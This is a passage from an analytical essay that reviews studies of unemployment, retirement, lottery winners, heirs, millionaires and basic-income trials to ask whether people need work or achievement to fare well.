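Her list gives defenders of achievement only limited support. A dull, easy job can provide a timetable, colleagues and a position in society as well as a difficult one, and most of these things come from other people. Shared purpose is the closest to a good that people create for themselves, but a person can share in a purpose without contributing much to it.

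The Marienthal study can't show which of the five matters most, or how much any of them matters compared with money, because families there lost their wages, work and standing at the same time, during a depression. Later researchers have looked for cases in which people lose or regain one of these without the others.

### Dissatisfied people with ordinary days

People can be dissatisfied with their lives and still have pleasant days. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) compared life satisfaction with how people feel from moment to moment (affect). They interviewed 714 people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. About half worked full-time, and the rest were long-term unemployed and living on means-tested benefits.

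Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work. For each episode, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they had felt four positive emotions, such as "happy" and "relaxed", and four negative ones, such as "stressed". Net affect is the average positive rating minus the average negative rating. The score for the whole day is the average across episodes, weighted by how long each one lasted.

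Employed people rated their lives at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and unemployed people at 4.6. But their average net affect over the day was almost the same, at 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed. The table shows how long people spent on some of their activities and how satisfied they felt during them, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Activity | Satisfaction, employed | Satisfaction, unemployed | Time per day, employed | Time per day, unemployed |
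|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 8.55 | 8.27 | 0h 53m | 1h 42m |
| Watching television | 7.29 | 6.92 | 1h 38m | 2h 37m |
| Looking after children | 7.14 | 7.85 | 0h 20m | 0h 40m |
| Working | 6.69 | – | 5h 57m | – |
| Housework | 6.45 | 6.40 | 1h 05m | 2h 13m |
| Looking for a job | 5.76 | 4.86 | 0h 01m | 0h 34m |

The unemployed enjoyed almost every activity less than the employed did, apart from looking after children, but they made up for this by spending much of the day on things that people enjoy more than work. Knabe and colleagues estimated that if the employed kept their own timetable but felt as the unemployed did during each activity outside work, their daily score would fall by 0.45. The way the unemployed spent their time added 0.46, which offset the loss. On Sundays, when most of the employed were also off work, the employed felt better than the unemployed.

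The two groups differed in many ways besides work. The employed had more than three times the household income, and 55% had a degree, compared with 14% of the unemployed. Interviewers approached unemployed people in employment offices and offered them 10 euros, and about 15% agreed. They wrote to employed people at home, and few accepted. So unemployment alone can't explain the whole 2.5-point gap in life satisfaction. The extra money and education of the employed make it more surprising that their days felt no better.

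The choice of emotions is a more serious limitation. The list omitted pride and a sense of purpose but included "relaxed" and "stressed", which lower the score of almost any difficult activity. A woman struggling to fit a plank might well score lower than her neighbour watching television, even if her evening in the shed was the best part of her week. Bramble's point that people barely notice absorbing pleasures while having them also applies here. The study shows that unemployed people's days contain about as much comfort and cheerfulness as other people's, but it may miss some of the satisfaction of doing something well.

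British data show a similar pattern. Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, used a nationally representative survey from 2014 and 2015. Unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe report that the unemployed enjoyed their days at least as much as the employed. Employed people rated working and commuting among their least enjoyable activities.

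How badly off these people are depends on the theory of wellbeing. Hedonists should go by how people feel from day to day, and on these figures the unemployed lose little or nothing. They lose a great deal if a person's wellbeing is her own judgement of how her life is going, a theory Plant rejects. So a skeptic who thinks achievement is good only for the pleasure it brings can use these studies, but one who relies on people's judgements of their lives has to explain why unemployed people judge theirs so harshly.

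### Retiring from unemployment

One explanation is that unemployed people feel they are failing to do what society expects of them. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, a working paper that a journal published in 2014, tested this by looking at what happens when they retire. They drew on a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who hold that people get some of their wellbeing from living up to the norms of the group they belong to. Adults of working age are supposed to have a job, and retired people are not. The theory therefore makes two predictions:

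- **People who retire from a job** meet the norm both before and after, so their satisfaction should stay roughly level.
- **People who retire from long-term unemployment** break the norm before retiring and meet it afterwards, so their satisfaction should rise, even though they were not working before and are not working now.

Hetschko and colleagues used data from 1984 to 2009 from a German survey that interviews the same people every year. Among 2,115 people who retired from a job, average life satisfaction barely changed, going from 7.17 to 7.16, although about 31% became more satisfied and about 31% became less satisfied. Among 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment, the average rose from 6.12 to 6.47.

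Some of the rise could have come from better health or a slightly higher income, so they also estimated the gain with such changes held constant. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they put this gain at about 0.3 points for an average long-term unemployed man with a partner, and nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work. By comparison, they say, getting married raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points. Women who had been unemployed only once hardly gained, while those with earlier spells of unemployment did, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

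Unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire, which is good evidence against part of Jahoda's explanation. Their days stay much the same, because retirement doesn't give them a timetable, colleagues or a common task. If they had been dissatisfied mainly because they lacked these, retiring should not have helped. Of the items on Jahoda's list, retirement changes only their status.

Other studies that Hetschko and colleagues cite suggest that norms matter. In Britain, the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people is smaller in regions where unemployment is high, presumably because being out of work is less shameful there. Another study used regional votes on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly people believe in work, and found a smaller gap where that belief was weaker.

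But Hetschko and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the norm is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. Retirement also brings a secure income and ends the worry of never finding another job. They themselves cite evidence that unemployment has lasting effects on wellbeing because it makes people fear losing work again. An older man who no longer has to worry about income or finding work may become more satisfied even if he never cared what society expected of him. Retirement also ends the search for work, which the unemployed in Berlin and Magdeburg disliked more than anything else they did.

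After retiring, people who had been unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied with life than those who had been employed. Hetschko and colleagues think most of this gap existed before they lost their jobs. The 258 people in their study who lost their jobs two to three years before retiring had averaged only 6.31 while they were working, against about 7.2 for those who kept their jobs. Comparing each person's satisfaction at different times, and allowing for health and income, they estimate that this last period of unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.25 to 0.29 points, much less than the raw gap between employed and unemployed people.

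Skeptics can take the rise in satisfaction on retirement to show that people who stopped wanting a job lost nothing by not having one. Defenders can reply that these people's preferences merely adapted, so they rate their lives more highly without having gained whatever they were missing. Both sides predict a rise, so it can't show which is right.

Hetschko and colleagues end by suggesting that hope keeps the unemployed unhappy, because people who can still imagine getting a job don't stop wanting one. But a recent German study by Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025), *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, found that poor prospects of finding new work went with especially large falls in life satisfaction. People with good prospects were better off in some respects, such as satisfaction with their leisure, than they had been in work.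 Perhaps the worst position is to want a job without expecting to get one, since people who expect to start work soon can enjoy their time off, and retired people no longer want a job.

### Paid work in a refugee camp

The unemployed Germans had benefits to live on and many ways to fill a day. Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with people who had little of either. Their subjects were 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment. Most of them had fled an ethnic cleansing campaign in Myanmar in 2017. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% screened positive for depression.

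The researchers randomly assigned the refugees, by camp block, to one of three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about 60 US cents) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for the same survey. The work group also received about 450 taka a week, but had to work an average of three days a week for it. Comparing the work and cash groups separates the effect of working from the effect of the money.

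The job took about two and a half hours a day. Workers walked around the block four times and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping, going to the market or sitting at a tea stall. The record sheets used pictures, so workers did not need to read. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations needed the information to provide better services.

Work improved scores on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone improved them by 0.06, which could be chance. Work improved depression scores by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), while a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the camps improved them by 0.15. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where people can't easily inflate their scores to please an interviewer.

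After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. In the published article, Hussam and colleagues report that 66% of them would give up cash payments to keep working unpaid. In a working-paper version, about 70% were willing to work unpaid, and 55% still chose to when they could have had 200 taka for answering a brief survey instead. The 200 taka was about as much as the average refugee had in savings, so these people wanted the work quite strongly. This matters for desire theories, because an optimizer that delivered only the money would have left most of them without something they wanted.

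It is less clear what they wanted from the job. The researchers tried several ways of finding out, and most of Jahoda's list did badly:

- **Structure.** They gave some workers a calendar showing their working days in advance, and it made no difference to their wellbeing.
- **Contact.** Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who received cash.
- **Activity.** People who had been most idle before the experiment did not benefit more.
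- **Purpose and public standing.** Workers ranked themselves hardly any higher in their communities once the researchers allowed for how they ranked themselves in their families.
- **Standing in the family.** Men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash felt slightly less so, if anything. Women's sense of their value rose in both groups.

Hussam and colleagues did not vary most of these features at random, so they can't rule any of them out. Social standing is a possible explanation here, as it was for the German retirees. The men may have wanted to be the ones who supported their families, and a gift of money can't make someone a breadwinner. That desire resembles the ferryman's wish to have islanders depend on him.

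Something about doing the job, beyond having the title of worker, seems to have helped, because workers' wellbeing fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each day since they last worked. The benefit probably didn't come from achievement in Bradford's sense, because a task that people master in three weeks is not very difficult. The workers made many mistakes at first, but from the third week only about 5% of them made any. The experiment therefore supports the value of useful activity more strongly than the value of achievement.

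The results also reverse the German pattern. In Germany, unemployed people had ordinary days but rated their lives badly. In the camps, work improved mood much more than cash did, but both raised life satisfaction significantly. One likely reason is that the Germans could replace work with better ways of spending their time. Men in the camps already spent about three hours a day socialising and two and a half hours idle, and had few other ways to fill the time. The extra money also meant more to refugees whose median savings were zero than it would to most people in Germany.

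Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against extending its results to other settings. The job was part-time and low-stress, and it lasted only eight weeks. The participants had lost their homes and were not free to look for other work, and nearly everyone around them was in the same position. The experiment shows that money can fail to replace work for people in these conditions. It provides little evidence about whether a healthy retiree with a pension and a garden would benefit from the same job.

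### Does retirement make people depressed?

Far more people stop working because they retire than because a factory closes or they lose their country. Odone, Gianfredi and colleagues (2021), in *Does retirement trigger depressive symptoms?*, reviewed 41 studies and pooled results for 557,111 people. They estimate that retirement reduces the odds of depression by 17% (odds ratio 0.83), with a plausible range of 7% to 26%.

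Fifteen studies found less depression among retired people, six found more, and twenty found no clear difference. The benefit was larger in the better studies that followed people over time, with an odds ratio for depression of 0.76. Studies that compared workers and retirees at a single point in time found no clear benefit.

Comparisons between retirees and people still working are hard to interpret because people do not retire at random. Someone whose health is failing may stop work early, while those still working at 68 tend to be the people who were well enough to continue, so retirement looks harmful and work looks healthy. The bias can also make retirement look beneficial, since people with good pensions and plenty of plans can retire when they like. Following the same person for several years helps, but not if an illness causes both the retirement and the low mood.

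Pension rules offer a way around this. In the period that Hetschko and colleagues studied, the ordinary German pension age was 65. People aged 64 and 65 are about equally healthy, but many more of the latter have retired. Suppose 30% of people just below the age have retired and 60% of people just above it, and that 12% of the younger group are depressed but only 10.5% of the older group. If nothing else changes at that birthday, the extra retirements must have caused the fall in depression. Dividing 1.5 by 30 gives the effect, a fall of 5 percentage points in the risk of depression among people who retired because they had reached the pension age. (These shares are invented.)

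Pension reforms provide similar comparisons. Germany gradually raised the age at which unemployed people born after 1941 could draw an early pension, so people born a few years apart could retire at different ages for reasons unrelated to their health. But these comparisons measure the effect on people who retire when the rules allow it, and who may have wanted to stop anyway. They don't show how someone who loved her job would feel if she lost it at 50.

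*The causal effect of retirement on health* (2022) gathers 576 results from 61 studies that try to isolate cause and effect. Of these results, 36% indicate that retirement improves health, 15% indicate that it worsens health, and about half show neither. The results vary mainly because the studies measure health differently, especially in whether they measure deaths. The count is a rough guide, since a single study can contribute many results and a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. But more than twice as many results are favourable as unfavourable, which would be surprising if work were essential to people's health.

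In the most recent survey of the subject, *Impact of retirement transition on health, well-being and health behaviours* (2025), Vigezzi, Barbati and colleagues examined 15 systematic reviews and judged the evidence inconclusive. One of the reviews, also from 2021, linked retirement with more symptoms of depression, the opposite of what Odone and colleagues concluded. Vigezzi and colleagues rate both reviews as high quality. Studies also define retirement differently, with some counting anyone who has left the workforce and others only people who call themselves retired.

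Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between people. Vigezzi and colleagues report that better-off retirees generally improve in mental health and exercise more, while poorer ones are more likely to decline. Money is one possible reason, because an active retirement costs more than an inactive one. But Odone and colleagues note that retirement seems particularly good for people leaving strenuous jobs, which poorer people are more likely to have.

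Measures of mood may also miss some losses. One of the 15 reviews found weak evidence that people who retire from mentally complex jobs lose some verbal abilities faster. If that is right, a retired engineer could feel well while losing abilities that her work had kept in use. A hedonist would care about this only if it affected how the engineer felt. Hirji, who thinks achievement consists in testing the limits of one's capacities, could count it as a loss regardless of how she felt.

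### Does it matter who decides?

Retirement seems to go worse for people who did not choose it. *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults* (2022) pools four estimates covering 14,604 people and puts the risk of depression after involuntary retirement at 1.31 times the risk for people still in work (plausible range 1.13 to 1.51). Odone and colleagues, who pooled mostly studies that did not separate voluntary from involuntary retirement, found a lower risk. They suggest that people's control over the change may explain some of the difference.

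This supports the case for autonomy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The four estimates come from only three articles, and they compare involuntary retirees with people who were still working, not with people who chose to retire. "Involuntary" also covers people who stopped working because of illness, family problems or a business closing. Someone who gives up work to nurse a dying husband has reasons to be depressed besides the lack of choice. Depression can also push people out of work. In the same meta-analysis, people who were already depressed were 1.7 times as likely to retire involuntarily later.

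Some of the German data are hard to reconcile with the idea that choice is what counts. Unemployed people on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and Hetschko and colleagues suspect that such rules covered most of the long-term unemployed in their sample. These people became more satisfied when they retired, although many of them had no choice. However, the study included only people who did not intend to go back to work, so they had at least accepted their retirement. Hetschko and colleagues do not recommend compulsory retirement, and they point out that a government that forced people to retire could not make them accept it.

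Perhaps, then, people's satisfaction depends less on whether they chose to retire than on whether they wanted to. Many of the retired Germans were in roughly the position of the person Wall imagined, who gets what she would have chosen but doesn't control whether she gets it. Their higher satisfaction suggests that people can be satisfied without control when the result suits them, though it doesn't refute Wall. To learn how much control adds, researchers would need to compare people who chose to retire with people who were equally glad to retire but had no choice.

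In practice, letting people choose is still a good way to make sure that the people who retire are the ones who want to. Odone and colleagues recommend more flexibility over when people retire. An optimizer that cared only about satisfaction would have a reason to agree, though it would value choice only as a means to satisfaction.

### How much this helps the skeptic

A skeptic can fairly conclude that many people do not need paid work to be satisfied, as long as they have enough money, other ways to spend their time and an accepted reason for not working. The unemployed in Germany lacked an accepted reason, and the refugees had little of any of the three. Being able to choose when to leave work also seems to matter, though it is hard to separate this from wanting to leave.

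Paid work is not the same as achievement, however. Some jobs involve little achievement, and people can achieve a good deal outside their jobs. A retired woman who spends two winters building a boat may be achieving more than she did in an office. None of these studies measured how much people kept achieving after they left work, so contented retirees could be evidence either that people can do without achievement or that these retirees have found better ways to achieve things.

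Most retirees can also look back on decades of work. The unemployed Germans who retired at 60 under the special rules, for example, needed at least 15 years of pension insurance. Hetschko and colleagues found no sign that being unemployed just before retirement spoiled people's satisfaction afterwards, but that finding covers only the end of a working life. A defender of achievement could say that retired people are content partly because they have already done something with their lives. People who have never needed to earn a living, such as heirs, would be a better test of that suggestion than retirees.

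## How do leisured classes, heirs and lottery winners fare?

People argued about how inherited wealth affects heirs long before anyone surveyed heirs' wellbeing. The best-known arguments are about whole classes that lived on such wealth.

### The idle rich

The economist Thorstein Veblen gave the classic description of a leisured class in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). By leisure he meant spending time unproductively, not idleness. Upper classes stayed out of farming and manufacturing, but they governed, fought, hunted and led religious ceremonies. They also spent years on accomplishments with no practical use, such as dead languages, elaborate manners and the breeding of racehorses. Veblen thought they did this mainly to impress others, since a man who can write Latin verse must have had years to spare and so must be rich. He also believed that people dislike futile effort, and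 that this led the rich to invent social duties and charitable committees that made them feel useful.

On Bradford's account, writing good Latin verse is an achievement even if nobody needs the verse. Members of Veblen's leisure class did not need to do anything difficult, but many did, often to outdo one another. The class therefore can't show how people fare without achievement.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes thought that most of the rich of his day had "failed disastrously" at living with leisure. He called them "our advance guard" because he predicted that within a century people might need to work only fifteen hours a week, and he doubted that they would know what to do with the rest of their time. He also mentioned the nervous breakdowns of well-off wives whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks.

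Keynes was reporting an impression, and he limited his complaint to people with an independent income but no associations, duties or ties. Such people lack most of what Jahoda thought a job supplies, so they may have suffered from loneliness or the lack of a role. The wives were in a similar position, and few professions would have admitted them if they had wanted to work. Keynes expected later generations to use their freedom better.

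Bertrand Russell was more enthusiastic about leisure. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) he proposed a four-hour working day and credited the old leisure class with most of what we call civilisation, including the arts and sciences. But he thought supporting such a class was a very wasteful way to produce civilisation, since for every Charles Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who cared mainly about hunting foxes and punishing poachers. He wanted to spread leisure more widely and educate people to use it. He conceded that someone who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly has nothing to do. But he thought people chose passive pleasures, such as watching films and football matches, because work tired them out, and he expected them to take up more active ones if they were less tired.

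Darwin had family money and never needed a job, so he shows that people can achieve a great deal without having to earn a living. He doesn't show how common this is, and the historical record is a poor guide. Nobody surveyed eighteenth-century aristocrats about how satisfied they were with their lives, and the diaries that survive come from people who liked writing. Aristocrats also had servants, high status and power over their tenants, any of which might have kept them content. Many of them spent their time on politics, sport, scholarship and rivalry, so their contentment would show at most that people can find things to do when they don't have to work.

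### Lottery winners

Lotteries allow a fairer test of how unearned money affects people, because chance decides who gets it. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. It compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. In one lottery, each big winner was matched with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. The survey received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69%. The survey letter did not mention lotteries, so players had little reason to slant their answers.

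The table shows the estimated effect of winning $100,000 after tax.

| Measure | Effect in standard deviations | Effect in points | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 6 | Very unlikely |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10 | Unlikely |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10 | Yes |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.07 on a scale from 12 to 48 | Yes |

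These effects are small, but the gain in life satisfaction lasted and was, if anything, larger among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. (The 2020 article by Lindqvist and colleagues gives the gain as 0.034 standard deviations instead of 0.037.) At the rate in the table, a prize of $400,000 would raise life satisfaction by nearly 0.3 points, a little more than the VoxEU summary's estimate for getting married.

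As with the unemployed, people's judgements of their lives changed more than their feelings did. Players who were satisfied with their lives were usually happy too, but Lindqvist and colleagues could rule out an effect on happiness as large as the effect on life satisfaction. The winners seem to have rated their lives more highly mainly because they were pleased with their finances. Controlling for financial satisfaction removes 73% of the effect on life satisfaction, and the money had no clear effect on how satisfied people were with their health, friends or relatives. A hedonist should conclude that the money did these people little good and no noticeable harm.

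If earning money is part of what makes it satisfying, lottery money should do less for people than the same amount of earned income. Lindqvist and colleagues worked out how much extra income each prize could provide every year for 20 years, then compared the effect of that income with the difference in wellbeing between richer and poorer Swedes, most of whose income presumably came from work. The lottery money raised life satisfaction by about as much as this comparison predicted, but improved happiness and mental health by only about a third of the predicted amount. Perhaps earning money makes people happier in a way that winning it doesn't. But cheerful and healthy people may also find it easier to earn money, which would produce the same shortfall.

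Lindqvist and colleagues also report that winners cut their work only modestly and spread the reduction evenly over the years. In an earlier study of Swedish winners, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) estimated that annual earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize. At that rate, someone who won $400,000 would earn about $4,000 less a year, while the average player in the survey had been earning about $35,000.

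One reason is that most prizes were too small to live on. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 provides about $6,000 a year, and the typical household in the survey had $47,000 a year to spend before the win. Only 95 respondents had won more than $600,000. The Swedish results are good evidence that people can go on enjoying money they did nothing to earn, but provide little evidence about living without work.

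The popular belief that winning the lottery doesn't make people happier comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners were no happier, and they took less pleasure in ordinary activities such as seeing friends and watching television. With only 22 winners, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the comparison group came from phone books, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted the 1978 result to an effect per $100,000, they got 0.014 standard deviations, almost the same as their own estimate for happiness.

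### Heirs and self-made millionaires

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie believed that leaving a child enormous wealth "generally deadens the talents and energies" of the child and leads to a less useful and less worthy life. Such a life is not necessarily less happy. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, tested whether heirs are also less happy.

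Donnelly and colleagues used two surveys that a research company had carried out in 17 countries for a large financial institution. The first covered 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. The second covered 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, who rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Respondents also ticked the sources that had contributed most to their wealth. The researchers counted inheritance and a spouse or partner as unearned, and everything else, including investments and property profits, as earned.

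| | All sources earned | All sources unearned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, 1 to 7 | 5.88 (1,337 people) | 5.66 (108 people) | 0.22 |
| Happiness, 1 to 10 | 7.89 (1,195 people) | 7.66 (88 people) | 0.23 |

These averages are adjusted for wealth, age, sex, marriage, retirement and country, and the gaps are small. The heirs' average of 7.66 out of 10 does not suggest that they had failed disastrously, though Keynes might reply that he meant only heirs without duties or ties.

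Even the small gaps are uncertain. The second, taken alone, could easily be due to chance, because so few people in that survey had only unearned wealth. Donnelly and colleagues got a stronger result when they used everybody's answers. In both surveys, people with a larger share of unearned sources of wealth had lower wellbeing, and this was unlikely to be due to chance. But in the second survey, happiness had almost no connection with that share until the researchers adjusted for the other differences between people.

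The measure is also crude. It counts sources of wealth rather than the amount from each, so a woman who inherited $10 million and saved $100,000 from her salary scores 50%, the same as a woman who inherited $100,000 and saved $10 million. An heir who invested an inheritance successfully would also count as having partly earned the fortune. Such errors tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap could be larger than the gap measured in the surveys.

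The gap may also have nothing to do with earning. Donnelly and colleagues point out that happier people may be more likely to get rich, and that earners and heirs may differ in intelligence or conscientiousness. People who build a fortune from nothing are unusual, and their drive might have made them just as satisfied if they had inherited the money, since they would probably have found something else to pursue. An heir may also have lost a parent to get the money, or may feel that other people think it is undeserved. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give fortunes to some people at random and let others earn them, and they are unlikely to get funding for that.

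Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that earning a fortune rather than inheriting it adds about 0.2 points of felt satisfaction. They can't show what else the heirs lack. Carnegie might say that he was worried about exactly those heirs who are content but have done nothing with their lives.

### How millionaires spend their time

Being rich enough not to work doesn't seem to stop people working. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, 2019) compared wealthy Dutch people with the general population in two studies, the first with 863 wealthy respondents and 1,232 others, and the second with 690 and 306. The wealthy spent as much time working as everybody else. An earlier version (2018) also reports that they spent the same amount of time cooking and shopping, and more on household chores.

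Millionaires spent more of their free time than the general population on active things, such as exercise and volunteering, and less on relaxing or watching television. Business Insider reports that millionaires spent 24.3% of their time on passive leisure, compared with 30.2% for the general population. According to the earlier version, active leisure helps explain why the millionaires were more satisfied with their lives. In the second study, millionaires also had more control over what they did at work.

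Russell would have liked the finding about active leisure, but it doesn't support his explanation. He thought people would choose active pleasures once they worked less, and these millionaires worked as much as other people. Money may have helped in other ways, such as by paying for a sailing club. Energetic people may also be more likely both to become rich and to go running.

Defenders of autonomy can cite the finding that people who could afford to stop working kept working, in jobs where they could make their own decisions. We would expect this if people want to run their own lives when they can afford to. However, many millionaires presumably got rich by owning businesses, and business owners have more control over their work whether or not they value that control. The finding is also an average across people of every age and source of wealth, so there could still be a group of heirs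 who do nothing at all.

### A guaranteed income

Most lottery prizes are too small to replace a salary, and most millionaires have already made their money, so we also need evidence about ordinary people who get a regular income for doing nothing. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German trial that paid people 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, for three years, on the sole condition that they fill in surveys. The figures here come from the version updated in March 2026.

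The money came from Mein Grundeinkommen, an organisation that campaigns for a basic income. More than two million people applied. The researchers selected people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month after tax, and they excluded anyone on long-term unemployment benefits. They sorted the applicants into groups of 32 similar people and chose two from each group at random to receive the money. In the end, 107 people received it and 1,580 did not. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%.

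The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Because recipients and controls differed slightly at the start, Bohmann and colleagues calculated most effects twice, once from how much people changed and once from their scores during the trial alone.

| Outcome | During the payments, from changes | During the payments, from scores alone | 18 months after the payments ended, from changes |
|---|---|---|---|
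| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Purpose in life | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Perceived autonomy | – | 0.32 | – |

These effects are large. The German recipients, who didn't have to do anything for the money, gained about as much in mental health as the refugees in Bangladesh gained from paid work.

Recipients were as likely to have a job as the control group, though their working hours fell slightly, and official employment records matched their survey answers. They saved more than a third of the money and gave away 7% to 8% of it. They also spent about an hour and 20 minutes more a week with friends.

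The result for purpose is less certain than the others. By chance, recipients started the trial with a slightly lower sense of purpose than the control group, so some of their gain may be a return to normal. When Bohmann and colleagues compared scores alone, the effect was half as large and could have been due to chance. More than half of the larger estimate also comes from a fall in the control group's sense of purpose, perhaps because some of them were disappointed at missing out on 43,200 euros. Bohmann and colleagues argue against this explanation by showing that the control group's satisfaction moved in line with that of other Germans, but that comparison did not include purpose. Still, three years of unearned income showed no sign of making recipients' lives feel pointless.

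Recipients also felt more autonomous, and in a free-form question a quarter said the money had given them more freedom of choice. The researchers did not ask about autonomy before the payments began, so they could not adjust for any initial difference. Raz would point out that feeling autonomous is not the same as being autonomous, but the feeling had some basis here, because a person with an extra 1,200 euros a month can afford to retrain or leave a bad job. Recipients also became more satisfied with their work in the second half of the trial. Their benefactor supported their autonomy indirectly, by giving them more options and letting them choose.

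Six and 18 months after the money stopped, recipients still had, on average, 91% of the improvement in a combined index of mental health, purpose and life satisfaction. Their extra satisfaction with their income faded, which suggests that something other than the money sustained the improvement. Bohmann and colleagues credit savings, friendships, better sleep and better work. About 70% of the control group answered the last survey, compared with 93% of the recipients, so the long-term results are somewhat less reliable.

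These effects are puzzlingly large compared with those of the Swedish lotteries. On a single question about life satisfaction, the German payments produced a gain of 0.35 standard deviations, while a Swedish prize worth more than twice as much produced a tenth of that gain. The German recipients were younger and mostly poorer than the Swedish winners, and researchers surveyed them while they were still receiving the money or soon afterwards. The recipients also knew they were in a much-discussed trial of basic income, and may have wanted it to look successful. Bohmann and colleagues doubt this, partly because recipients were no keener on a basic income for everyone than the control group was.

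Bohmann and colleagues suggest instead that regular payments do people more good than a lump sum, which a winner has to manage and soon gets used to. The Swedish data are weak evidence against this. Some Swedish winners received between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years, which is close to a basic income, but Lindqvist and colleagues found clear benefits only among lump-sum winners. The evidence is weak because the monthly prizes were larger on average and only 378 monthly winners responded.

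The most similar American trial was much less encouraging. Between 2020 and 2023, the research organisation OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second. Bohmann and colleagues report that, over the trial as a whole, the American researchers could rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

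Bohmann and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference:

- **Sharing.** American recipients lived in households of three people on average, so each person had less of the money and less say over how to spend it. The Germans all lived alone when the trial began.
- **Public services.** Germany has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so recipients could spend the money on improving their lives instead of on basic needs.
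- **Work.** Some American recipients left the workforce, and may have lost the structure and company that a job provides.

The third explanation can't explain much of the gap between the two trials. OpenResearch estimated that labour force participation fell by about 2 percentage points. Even if everyone who left work had lost a full standard deviation in mental health, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the gap. The first explanation is more plausible, and it also bears on autonomy, since it implies that money helps people most when they control how it is spent. But nobody has tested it by giving the same amount to single people and to families in the same country. The German trial was also small, and its results may partly reflect luck.

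Neither trial shows how people would live if they never had to work again. All the recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been unwise. Bohmann and colleagues acknowledge that people might work less if the payments lasted longer.

### Too much free time

Studies of money reveal little about idleness if the people who get the money keep working. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield studied free time directly in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, using two surveys covering 35,375 Americans in all.

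In the first survey, 13,639 people with jobs reported how much free time they had on a working day and how satisfied they were with their lives. Satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours and then levelled off. Only 3.5% of these people had more than five hours, though.

The second survey covered 21,736 people, with and without jobs, who described everything they had done the previous day and rated their lives from 0 to 10. The researchers counted an activity as free time if at least 90% of a separate group of people thought of it that way. People with two to five hours of free time rated their lives higher than people with less or more. Above about three and a half hours, each additional hour went with a rating about 0.04 points lower, so people with ten free hours rated their lives about a quarter of a point lower than people with four. The pattern remained when the researchers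 left out the unemployed, and when they left out people over 66.

A quarter of a point is not much, and the amount of free time explained only about 0.3% of the differences in people's ratings. It is also unclear what causes what. Someone who is ill or depressed may spend ten hours on the sofa because they feel bad. The researchers allowed for age, income, education and several other things, but not for health.

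How people spent the time made a difference. Another group of respondents decided which activities were productive, meaning that the time did not feel wasted and might feel useful, fulfilling or worthwhile. Their list included hobbies, running, golf, playing sports with children, and sex. Long hours of unproductive free time went with lower ratings, but long hours of productive free time did not. More time spent socialising went with higher ratings across the whole range.

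The result for productive time rests on people who had little of it. The benefit seemed to level off at only 13 minutes a day, so the survey is weak evidence about someone who fills ten hours a day with hobbies. The researchers also ran two experiments in which people imagined having different amounts of free time. People expected to feel worse with a great deal of it, partly because they would feel unproductive, and this effect was weaker if they imagined using the time productively. These expectations may reflect what people have learned to think about idleness, however, and Keynes thought that people of his day had learned to strive rather than to enjoy themselves.

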